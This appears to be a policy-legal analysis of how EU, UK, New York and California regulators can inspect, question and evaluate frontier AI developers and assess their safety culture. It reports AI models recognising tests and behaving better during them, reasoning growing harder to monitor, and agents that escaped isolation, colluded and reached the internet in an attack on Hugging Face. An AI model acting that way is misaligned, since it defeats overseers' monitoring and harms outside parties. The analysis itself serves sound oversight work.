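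EU legislators took most of this wording from the ECB's rules, including the judge's question about suspicion. That question is hard to answer for a routine inspection, because the AI Office may not suspect anything. A judge could still accept a modest measure, such as entry during office hours, more readily than a search of every employee's messages. The AI Office will therefore find it easiest to inspect without suspicion where the company cooperates or national law requires no court approval.

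The two kinds of inspection differ most in how they end. An ECB inspector who finds a bad practice that breaks no rule can grade it, recommend a remedy and come back to check. Under Article 75c, the AI Office either moves towards a decision that the company has broken the Act or closes the proceedings. Its officials can mention a worrying practice to the company informally, but the Act provides no formal finding for conduct that is lawful but unwise. The Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision from the company in cases of non-compliance, which gives the company another reason to treat every inspection as the start of a legal dispute.

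### Why inspections cover systems and not models

Article 75a(4) of the AI Act allows inspections only for tasks "under this Section". That section covers market surveillance of AI systems and does not contain the duties of model developers. The European Parliament and Council confirm this limit in the recitals to the 2026 amendments, where they base the AI Office's inspection powers on its role as a market surveillance authority for AI systems.

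The division follows from the Act's history. EU product law has long allowed national officials to visit factories and warehouses, and the AI Office needed equivalent powers when it took over supervising some AI systems. Legislators wrote the rules on models separately, around documentation and technical evaluation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the AI Office's powers over model developers as "similar" to those of market surveillance authorities. The powers to demand documents and examine the product are similar, but the articles they cite do not let officials enter a developer's offices.

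When the AI Office inspects a company over its chatbot, inspectors could legitimately read chatbot records that also concern the underlying model, such as tests of whether the model gives users dangerous advice. Records of a model that the company tested but never released would normally fall outside the inspection, even if they were stored with the chatbot records.

### Whether inspection findings can support a case about a model

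Article 75a(8) lets the AI Office use information it collects under the article "only for the purpose of this Regulation". "This Regulation" means the whole AI Act, so a literal reading would let the Office use a document from an inspection of a chatbot in a case about the underlying model.

The rest of the text gives this reading some support. The legislators limited inspections to tasks "under this Section" in Article 75a(4), but did not use that narrow phrase in paragraph 8. Officials also need the company's consent to move information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but the text has no such rule for transfers within the AI Act.

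A developer would reply that this indirectly gives the AI Office a power that the legislators withheld. According to the recitals, the AI Office may not "circumvent the conditions and limits" of its specific powers by relying on a related general power. That passage concerns the powers over AI systems, but a developer could argue that, by the same principle, the Office should not use a chatbot inspection to search for evidence about a model.

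EU competition law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection as evidence for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry to check information it had found by chance. The competition rules of the time limited the use of information to the particular investigation, a stricter limit than "the purpose of this Regulation". In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court annulled two later inspection decisions because, before the first inspection, the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a separate suspicion that was not part of that inspection's stated subject.

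Suppose inspectors checking ChatGPT's safeguards find a memo showing that managers shortened a new model's safety tests. If they found it by chance, the AI Office could probably request it again under Article 91, which covers models, and would not need to rely on the inspectors' copy. If the Office had sent them to look for it, OpenAI would have a good argument that the inspection was a pretext. It is unclear whether the Office could use the copy itself as evidence against the model's developer, because neither the article nor the recitals settle the question.

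### Board meetings under AI law

Attending meetings is not among the inspection powers listed in Article 75a(4). Articles 88 to 94 do not mention it, and neither do the two best-known American laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. An AI regulator can therefore watch a board meeting or a launch review only if the company agrees.

Commitments are one way to obtain that agreement. Under Article 75b, a company under formal investigation over an AI system can offer commitments that ensure compliance, and the AI Office can make them binding. A company that had repeatedly released a chatbot with known faults might offer to let an observer attend its next few launch reviews. If it later excluded the observer, the Office could reopen the case and fine it. But this arrangement would be possible only after a suspected breach, and only if the company proposed it. Article 93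 also allows binding commitments about models, but these must be measures to reduce a systemic risk, and an observer's attendance would be harder to describe in those terms.

Recordings may be a useful substitute for attending meetings. Many companies record online meetings or have software transcribe them, and a recording shows who spoke, for how long and who interrupted whom, without a supervisor in the room to affect the discussion. The AI Office could request an existing recording of a launch review under Article 91 if it could explain why it needed the recording to assess compliance. A company can respond by not recording its difficult meetings, so requests would work best for meetings held before anyone expected one.

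### Inspections so far

Euractiv, Euronews and Uuk describe written requests and talks with developers in the AI Office's first months, but mention no inspection under Article 75a. An inspection could take place without the public hearing of it, because Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches but not its decisions to inspect.

The AI Office also has few people to send on inspections. Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 125 in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who do not work on enforcement. That is about twice the number of examiners the OCC once had at JPMorgan Chase alone. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed a staff of 200 to implement the Act, half of them in the unit responsible for AI safety.

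The AI Office has had more to inspect since 2 December 2026, when a ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider did not take reasonable safety measures. According to the recitals, those measures include correcting misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. To see how a company responds to such warnings, inspectors could ask for its log of misuse reports, check how long the company took to act on each one, and find out who decided to delay a fix until after the next release.

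## Model evaluations and reviews by outside experts

Written requests, interviews and inspections depend on what people at a company recorded or are willing to explain. A regulator can also run a model evaluation, which tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office do this even if the developer objects.

Bank supervisors have no power quite like this. The ECB investigates the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, but those are tools for measuring risk. An examiner cannot test how a bank's main products, such as mortgages, will behave. A bad loan may take years to fail, whereas a tester can ask an AI model for help with a cyberattack and read the answer within seconds.

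### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider of any general-purpose AI model complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, and it covers only models with systemic risk. Neither ground requires the AI Office to suspect a breach.

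Christoph describes Articles 91 to 93 as powers designed to escalate from document requests to evaluations to corrective measures. That is accurate for the first ground for an evaluation. Under the second ground, the AI Office does not need to have requested documents, and the words "in particular" suggest that it can act without an alert. It could therefore begin by evaluating a frontier model, though it would usually be wise to request the developer's test records first, so that its own testers can concentrate on what the developer left out.

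Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each EU member state, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so the AI Office could presumably consult the members in writing if a case were urgent.

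Unreleased models are harder for the European Commission to evaluate. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Article 91, the AI Office can ask about an unreleased model if the answer helps it judge the provider's compliance. Article 92 gives access to the model itself, but a developer could refuse on the ground that a research model does not yet meet the definition. The Commission could reply that the duty to assess systemic risk begins with the main training run, as it has told journalists. Unless a court accepts that argument, the Commission can be sure of its Article 92 power only for models on the market. Its evaluations will then come after the decision to launch, which is the decision that assessors of a developer's culture would most like to examine.

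### What access the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the practical rules. The Commission obtains access by adopting a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and a deadline. The decision may also set minimum requirements for the speed and volume of the model's responses. A thorough evaluation can involve many thousands of queries, so without such requirements a developer could formally comply but run the model too slowly for testers to finish.

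Article 2 of the regulation lists several kinds of access:

- **Application programming interface (API).** This is the connection through which customers' software sends questions to a model and receives answers. It shows testers roughly what a paying customer would see.
- **Internal access.** The regulation does not define this term, but it presumably covers versions and tools that only staff can use.
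- **Source code.** This is the software that the developer wrote to train or run the model.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. With them, testers can study the model's inner workings, or retrain it to find out whether its refusals conceal a dangerous ability.
- **Hosting infrastructure.** These are the computers on which the model runs, along with the surrounding security and monitoring.
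- **System state.** Testers can inspect and change what is happening inside the system during a conversation, for example to see how a changed intermediate step affects the answer.

The access may include everything the developer gives its own employees, who often work with versions that lack the public product's filters. The list of what the access may include is open-ended, so the Commission could in principle ask for more access than any employee has.

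Each request must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the AI Office only wants to know whether a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, API access is enough, and a demand for the weights would be hard to defend. The Office would have a stronger case for the weights if it suspected that the refusals were easy to remove. The regulation does not settle whether officials may take a copy of the weights away or must work on the developer's machines. The access decision would have to cover this, which would matter a great deal to the developer because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

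The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of its access, as far as is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them well, or work out what the AI Office suspects. But developers also need logs for security, for example to find out what a thief did with an evaluator's stolen password. A reasonable compromise would be to keep logging who connected and when, but not the content of the tests.

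An evaluation can take place before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The developer has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, and the regulation does not require the AI Office to share the evaluation results sooner. Withholding the results protects the tests, but the developer cannot fix weaknesses it does not know about, so the AI Office would have good reason to report serious problems early.

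### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or under the EU's procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the fastest route after an incident.

Under Article 3 of its regulation, the European Commission must consider three things when it judges an expert's independence:

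- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A stricter rule might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint, because many people who can test frontier models learned how while working for the developers or under contract to them. Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. But a firm that has tested a model for OpenAI may hope for more work from it, and the Commission has to judge how much that matters.

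Experts must declare their interests and keep the material secure. A developer may object to an expert but must give reasons. The Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard should prevent a developer from delaying an evaluation by disputing one expert after another.

### Testing AI systems

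For the AI systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT, the AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", under Article 75a(6)(a) in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It does not have to consult the AI Board or show that earlier information was insufficient. The EU's market surveillance rules also let officials obtain product samples under a cover identity. For a chatbot, that could mean opening an ordinary account and asking questions without the company knowing about the test.

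Testing a model can give different results from testing the system built on it. ChatGPT might block a dangerous request because a filter catches it, even though the underlying GPT model would have answered. Testing the system shows whether the public is protected today, while testing the model without the filter shows what would happen if the filter failed or if another company built a product without one.

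The power to demand explanations is useful for judging a company's culture. If testers find that a filter fails in Polish, the AI Office can order the company to explain why, and the answer might be that nobody tested the filter in Polish before launch. Article 92 provides only for access, so the AI Office has to put a similar question about a model in a written request under Article 91.

Under Article 75a(7), the AI Office can appoint auditors and independent experts, and it can borrow experts, auditors and investigative teams from national authorities that agree. The detailed independence tests do not apply under this provision, because the implementing regulation covers only models, but the AI Office could sensibly apply them anyway.

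### The AI Office's capacity and its use of Article 92

The AI Office has few people who can test a frontier model. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, the evaluation unit was reported to have 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The two unit figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting. A few days later, the office was reported to be adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, a job that involves much more than testing models (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

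The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his subjects include model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Pay makes it hard for the EU AI Office to recruit more evaluators. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The office can also hire only EU citizens. The UK's AI Security Institute, which can recruit from nearly anywhere for many technical posts, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It had more testers than the AI Office, but its legal powers are weaker because no law lets it compel a developer to provide access.

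The AI Office has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. In early December 2026, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open in December or January. If the AI Office judges the replies insufficient, it will meet the first ground for an evaluation and could demand access to the companies' models.

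The European Commission may prefer to keep talking to developers, as its officials expect to intensify their compliance dialogues (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). In an open letter, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, stronger measures, according to Uuk's summary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results.

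That capacity matters for one of the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which concerns reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A written answer would rely on the companies' own measurements, but evaluators with enough access could measure this independently.

### Expert reports under British financial law

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, Britain's financial regulators, the PRA and the FCA, can commission a report on a firm from an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The report can cover any matter on which the regulator could demand information from the firm. The regulator can appoint the expert itself or require the firm to appoint one it has nominated or approved, and the firm pays in either case. The regulator does not need to suspect a breach, so it can ask for a report on how a bank's board deals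 with bad news as well as on the bank's accounting.

The firm must give the expert reasonable help, and so must anyone who provides, or used to provide, services to the firm in connection with the matter. The expert can therefore spend months at the firm, reading files and talking to people, while the regulator's staff do other work.

One of the best-known reports concerned Royal Bank of Scotland's Global Restructuring Group, a unit for business customers in financial difficulty. After customers complained of mistreatment, the FCA commissioned the consultancy Promontory to review the unit with the accountancy firm Mazars. The reviewers found that the unit had concentrated on raising charges and reducing debt, and had paid too little attention to whether customers' businesses could survive. Staff often failed to record why they had raised a price, and the unit handled complaints badly. The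 reviewers traced much of this to management's priorities, which an examination of the loan contracts alone would not have revealed, although it would have shown the high charges. They did not uphold the most serious allegation, that the bank had engineered the transfer of healthy businesses to the unit.

The FCA published a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. Most section 166 reports stay confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge their quality. The expert also has a conflict of interest when the firm under review pays for the work, especially if the expert's employer sells the firm other services. The regulator's control over the appointment reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

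| Question | Article 92 (models) | Article 75a(6)(a) and (7) (systems) | Section 166 (UK finance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do experts examine? | A general-purpose AI model | AI systems and their compliance with the Act | Any matter on which the regulator could demand information |
| When? | Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | When needed for supervision | When the regulator wants a report; no breach needed |
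| Who chooses the experts? | The Commission | The AI Office | The regulator, or the firm with its approval |
| Who pays? | No provision for charging the developer | AI Office, which can recover its costs in cases of non-compliance | The firm |

Section 166 would suit a regulator like the AI Office, which has few staff and very rich companies to supervise. Under Article 92, more evaluations mean more public spending.

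### What an evaluation can show about safety culture

An evaluation can expose a gap between what a developer claims and how its model behaves, but it cannot establish why the gap arose. Suppose a developer reports that its new model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The AI Office's evaluators confirm this for single questions, but find that the model refuses only 70% of the same requests at the end of a long conversation. There are at least four possible explanations:

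1. The developer's testers never tried long conversations.
2. They did try them and found the weakness, but a manager left it out of the report.
3. The model passed the test, but a late update weakened its safeguards and nobody repeated the test.
4. The evaluators counted vague answers as help, while the developer counted them as refusals.

The users face the same risk in the first three cases, but the cultures behind them are very different. Hiding a known weakness is much worse than overlooking one. The fourth case may reflect only a disagreement about method, not a cultural problem.

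The evaluators can rule out some of these explanations themselves. They can rescore the answers using the developer's method, which would reveal any disagreement about vague answers. If they have access to earlier versions of the model, they can repeat the long conversations on each one to find out when the weakness appeared. If every version has it, a late update did not cause it. The evaluators still need to know whether the testers were aware of the weakness, and they cannot learn this from the model. The AI Office could then use Article 91 to request all test records and messages about long conversations from the month before launch. If these show that a tester reported the weakness and received no reply, the AI Office has strong evidence of a problem, but it cannot compel the tester to attend an interview and explain whether this was unusual.

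Differences in method complicate evaluations, and *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested the model's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have completed the task. This is cautious because it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would get a lower score from the same answers. The report also acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied on its alignment as the main safeguard. Evaluators could measure how hard the model is to monitor, but they could not tell from the model how carefully OpenAI had weighed the decision to release it.

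Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would explain what they decided at each point, and the AI Office would not prescribe the answer. These explanations would also help a culture assessment. If a company explained the same choice at five launches, an assessor could see whether its standards loosened when a competitor was ahead. However, companies would write the explanations for the regulator, so they might give the most defensible reason and leave out the real one.

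A good test result is even weaker evidence about a developer's culture than a bad one, because the developer may have been careful or the evaluators may have chosen easy questions. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes a good result harder to trust.

Repeated evaluations are more informative. If the AI Office tells a developer about a weakness in March and finds it again in the model released in September, it learns something about how the company responds to bad news. The Australian panel learned much the same from the Commonwealth Bank's slowness in fixing problems found by its internal auditors. Evaluators with employee-level access may also notice working habits that have little to do with the model's answers. For example, they might find that any engineer can switch off a safeguard without asking anyone, although the company's published policy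 requires two people to approve it.

### Whether Article 92 experts could review an organisation

Article 92 could arguably be used to send experts to study how a developer makes decisions. The first ground for an evaluation is to assess the provider's compliance, and some of the provider's obligations are organisational, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The structured dialogue before an evaluation also covers internal procedures.

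But a court would probably conclude from the rest of Article 92 that it does not cover a review of the organisation. The AI Office evaluates "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and can demand access only to that model. The implementing regulation likewise refers to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. Experts must also meet the criteria for the scientific panel, which include scientific or technical expertise in AI, so an organisational psychologist would probably not qualify. Even an expert who qualified would have no right to see the company's internal messages or meet its staff.

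The AI Office could still get some of the benefit in other ways. It could hire specialists in organisational culture as ordinary advisers to help it write Article 91 requests and interpret the replies. It could use the structured dialogue to ask how the company decides that testing is finished, though the company could decline to answer. For AI systems, Article 75a(7) is more promising because it mentions auditors and concerns compliance in general. The AI Office could appoint an auditor to examine how OpenAI handles reports that ChatGPT has given dangerous advice, including how long each fix took and who could postpone it. The audit could not cover decisions about an unreleased model.

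Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI developers. The teams would resemble the examiners based at the largest US banks and could observe how people work as well as how models behave. Article 92 does not authorise them, so the EU would need new legislation or the developers' consent.

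## Powers enacted or proposed outside the European Union

New York and California require frontier AI developers to send the state regular safety reports, but neither state's AI law obliges a company to answer questions about those reports. Officials who want to know more must rely mainly on older, general powers, most of which belong to the state attorneys general.

### What developers must tell New York

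New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) creates an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an extensive rewrite in March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

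The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must send DIGIT:

- a disclosure statement with the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, which they must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York and renew at least every two years;
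- a report on any critical safety incident, within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened or having good reason to believe so (smaller frontier developers have this duty too);
- a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model.

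The quarterly summaries are the most unusual of these duties, because they concern models that the public may never see. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were instances of an unreleased research model. But the Act does not require a company to attach the risk assessment itself to its summary, so a company could report that it found the risk from its internal coding agents acceptable without mentioning that two of the five assessors disagreed. A company can also propose a less frequent schedule, which DWT advises its readers to consider.

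The 72-hour deadline for incidents is strict, but the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

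The Hugging Face attack might not have met this definition if the Act had been in force. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the remaining question is whether the agents deceived the developer. Narayan describes how the agents, which were supposed to stay isolated from one another, found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. DIGIT could call this deception, but OpenAI could reply that the agents had exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone. A company could therefore make a reasonable case for not reporting such an incident, and DIGIT might never learn of it. Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT, so an employee who disagreed with the company's reading could file a report, but DIGIT does not have to review it.

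The department divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers, much as it charges banks and insurers for their supervision. This should make it easier to hire specialists than at the EU's AI Office, which depends on the EU budget. However, DIGIT has only begun to hire. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had just hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company.

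DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In the same month, Hochul established a state research centre to examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The RAISE Act does not give the centre a right of access to unreleased models, so it will probably have to test public ones or ask developers for help.

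### Whether DIGIT can question a developer

The RAISE Act contains no clause on subpoenas (binding demands for documents or testimony), examinations or interviews. DIGIT can ask a developer any question, and each large developer must name a contact person for "receiving inquiries" about the Act, plus two deputies, but the Act does not require the contact person to reply.

The department has much stronger powers over financial firms than over AI developers. Under New York's Banking Law, it can examine a bank's books and question its officers under oath. These powers apply to businesses that the Banking Law covers, but legislators put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law. DIGIT's staff can therefore learn from colleagues in the department how to assess a board, but they do not have those colleagues' right to enter a company and assess its board.

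The department can also issue subpoenas when it investigates misconduct under the state's Financial Services Law. That law deals mainly with banking, insurance and financial products, but its investigation powers extend to some other laws that the department enforces. DIGIT could argue that the RAISE Act is now one of them, because the Act lets it impose penalties for missing or false disclosure statements. A developer would reply that legislators gave nearly all the enforcement to the attorney general and would have mentioned subpoenas if they had wanted DIGIT to have them. The developer probably has the better argument for anything beyond the disclosure statements. The Act is not yet in force, so no court has ruled on the question.

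DIGIT must hold a hearing before it penalises a company over a disclosure statement. New York's general rules on administrative procedure allow the official in charge of a hearing to subpoena witnesses and records. But a hearing about whether a company concealed one of its owners would produce little information about how the company tests its models.

DIGIT's rulemaking power is probably its best chance of getting more information. DWT contrasts this power with California's AI law, which gives the responsible agency no such broad authority. Under section 1429, DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, including requirements for information from after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require a second report six months after each incident, with the date of every fix and the reason for any delay, to show how the company responded.

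A rule requiring engineers to attend interviews would be much harder to defend than one requiring another report, because it would create a new kind of power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same objection to compulsory interviews.

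Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain basic facts, such as names and addresses, and "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could try to use that phrase to add questions about governance, such as who can delay a launch and to whom that person reports. A developer might object that any extra information must be similar to the basic facts listed. If DIGIT's reading prevailed, the answers would stay fairly current, because a company must file a new statement whenever what it reported changes materially.

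### The New York attorney general's powers

The attorney general, who enforces most of the RAISE Act, can compel answers. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the Act, support other investigations and propose new policy. Its leader is Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. Hiring had only begun at the time of the announcement.

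Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general investigate businesses for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The RAISE Act does not itself give the attorney general a subpoena power. New York has used section 63(12) for decades against companies of every kind, so an AI developer could not object that the power exists only for financial firms. Unlike a bank examiner, the attorney general needs some reason to think the company has broken the law.

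The RAISE Act requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews risks before deploying a model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having a safety committee review every new model before launch, and a former employee tells the attorney general that the committee approved the last three by email within an hour. The attorney general could subpoena the emails and question the committee's members under oath. This would provide much of the evidence that a culture assessment needs, including testimony from individuals. The AI Office cannot compel individuals to testify about a model.

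The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company that promises only "appropriate review" gives the attorney general much less to investigate than one that promises a committee, a written opinion and a two-week wait, so a developer that expects subpoenas has a reason to keep its promises vague. The Act requires frameworks to describe these matters "in detail", which limits how vague they can be, but nobody yet knows how strictly a New York court would apply that phrase.

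The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need to compare what a company published with what its staff knew. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, must keep the missing information for five years, so the attorney general can subpoena it long after the launch. The duty does not cover emails or earlier drafts, which a company may delete under its normal policy.

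DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and quarterly summaries to the attorney general. For example, if a developer's summaries for March and June described the same unresolved problem in the same words, DIGIT might suspect that the company was ignoring its framework. It could then send both summaries to ASSET, which could demand the records behind them. This arrangement depends on DIGIT noticing something suspicious in a short document that the company's lawyers have already checked.

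DIGIT may also share reports with other governments. Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let other states read New York's reports securely without passing their own laws. More officials would see each summary, and one of them might spot a contradiction with something the company had told another state, but sharing would not add any information to the summaries.

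### California's reporting law

New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a year before New York's law.

| | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports? | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Must developers register? | Large developers must | No |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
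| If there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Can the office make new rules? | Yes, broadly | Not broadly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It is a sensible place to report imminent danger, but it has not traditionally examined how companies make decisions, and SB 53 gives it no power to do so. Like DIGIT, it receives summaries but has no right to the documents behind them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary is accurate.

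They also doubt that reports every three months can keep up with internal models. Engineers may retrain a model daily, connect it to new tools and let it start other models, and none of these changes has to count as important under the company's own criteria. A summary filed in March could describe a January assessment of a model that has since become much more capable. This matters less for a culture assessment, because habits change more slowly than models. But an assessor would still want to know who decides whether a change is large enough to justify a new assessment, and the summary need not include that.

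California may soon get better evidence from outside reviewers. In September 2026, according to StateScoop, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. What the state can learn about safety culture from the audits, if anything, will depend on whether auditors may read internal messages and speak to staff, or only test the models.

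### The California attorney general and the OpenAI lawsuit

California's attorney general has a broader investigative power than New York's. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code allow the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, to investigate matters within their responsibility, inspect records, send written questions and subpoena witnesses. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that they can do this without first accusing anyone, provided that the department has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. The court took this test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the US Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law.

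The California attorney general's subpoena power is among the powers over AI developers that most resemble a bank examiner's. Because the attorney general enforces SB 53, they could use a subpoena to ask a developer to prove that it follows its published framework, even if nobody has complained. Unlike a bank examination, however, the inquiry must concern compliance with some law. The attorney general's staff are also mainly litigators who gather evidence for a possible case and have no programme of regular visits, so developers are likely to treat their questions as the first step towards a lawsuit.

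On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can obtain evidence from the other, the state could demand internal documents and question current and former employees under oath. To show that the attack was foreseeable, it would want to know who had warned about the test environment, whom they told and what that person did next. Dutch supervisors ask much the same questions when they trace a decision through a bank.

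Elon Musk's earlier lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates what discovery can produce. In 2025 the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo in which he had criticised the conduct of the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had sent it to the independent directors before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. An outsider could not have learned of the memo from a published safety report.

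Discovery is still a poor substitute for supervision. It comes after the harm, it can take years, and the judge limits it to matters relevant to the claims. Witnesses prepare with lawyers and have strong reasons to say as little as possible. A court can order both sides to keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and if the parties settle early, most of the evidence may never come out. But discovery can produce a named employee's sworn account of a particular decision, which New York's and California's reporting duties do not.

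### When a regulator needs information to demand information

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in regulating models used only inside the company that built them. A regulator normally establishes that its law covers an activity before it demands information, assesses compliance and acts on any violation. With an internal model, the regulator cannot complete the first step alone, because whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, what it can do and how staff use it. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

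A company could train a very capable model and use it only to speed up its own research. The model would have no customers who might complain, and outside researchers and journalists could not test or review it. A regulator that suspected the model existed could write to the company, which could reply that it has no model covered by the law. Without further information, the regulator could not tell whether this was true.

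The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights from any covered developer "on request", according to Kwon and Casper. To use this power, the department would first have to know which companies were covered. The bill would also bar companies that did not cooperate from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. A developer that used its model only internally could therefore ignore its duties for years, and probably nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model.

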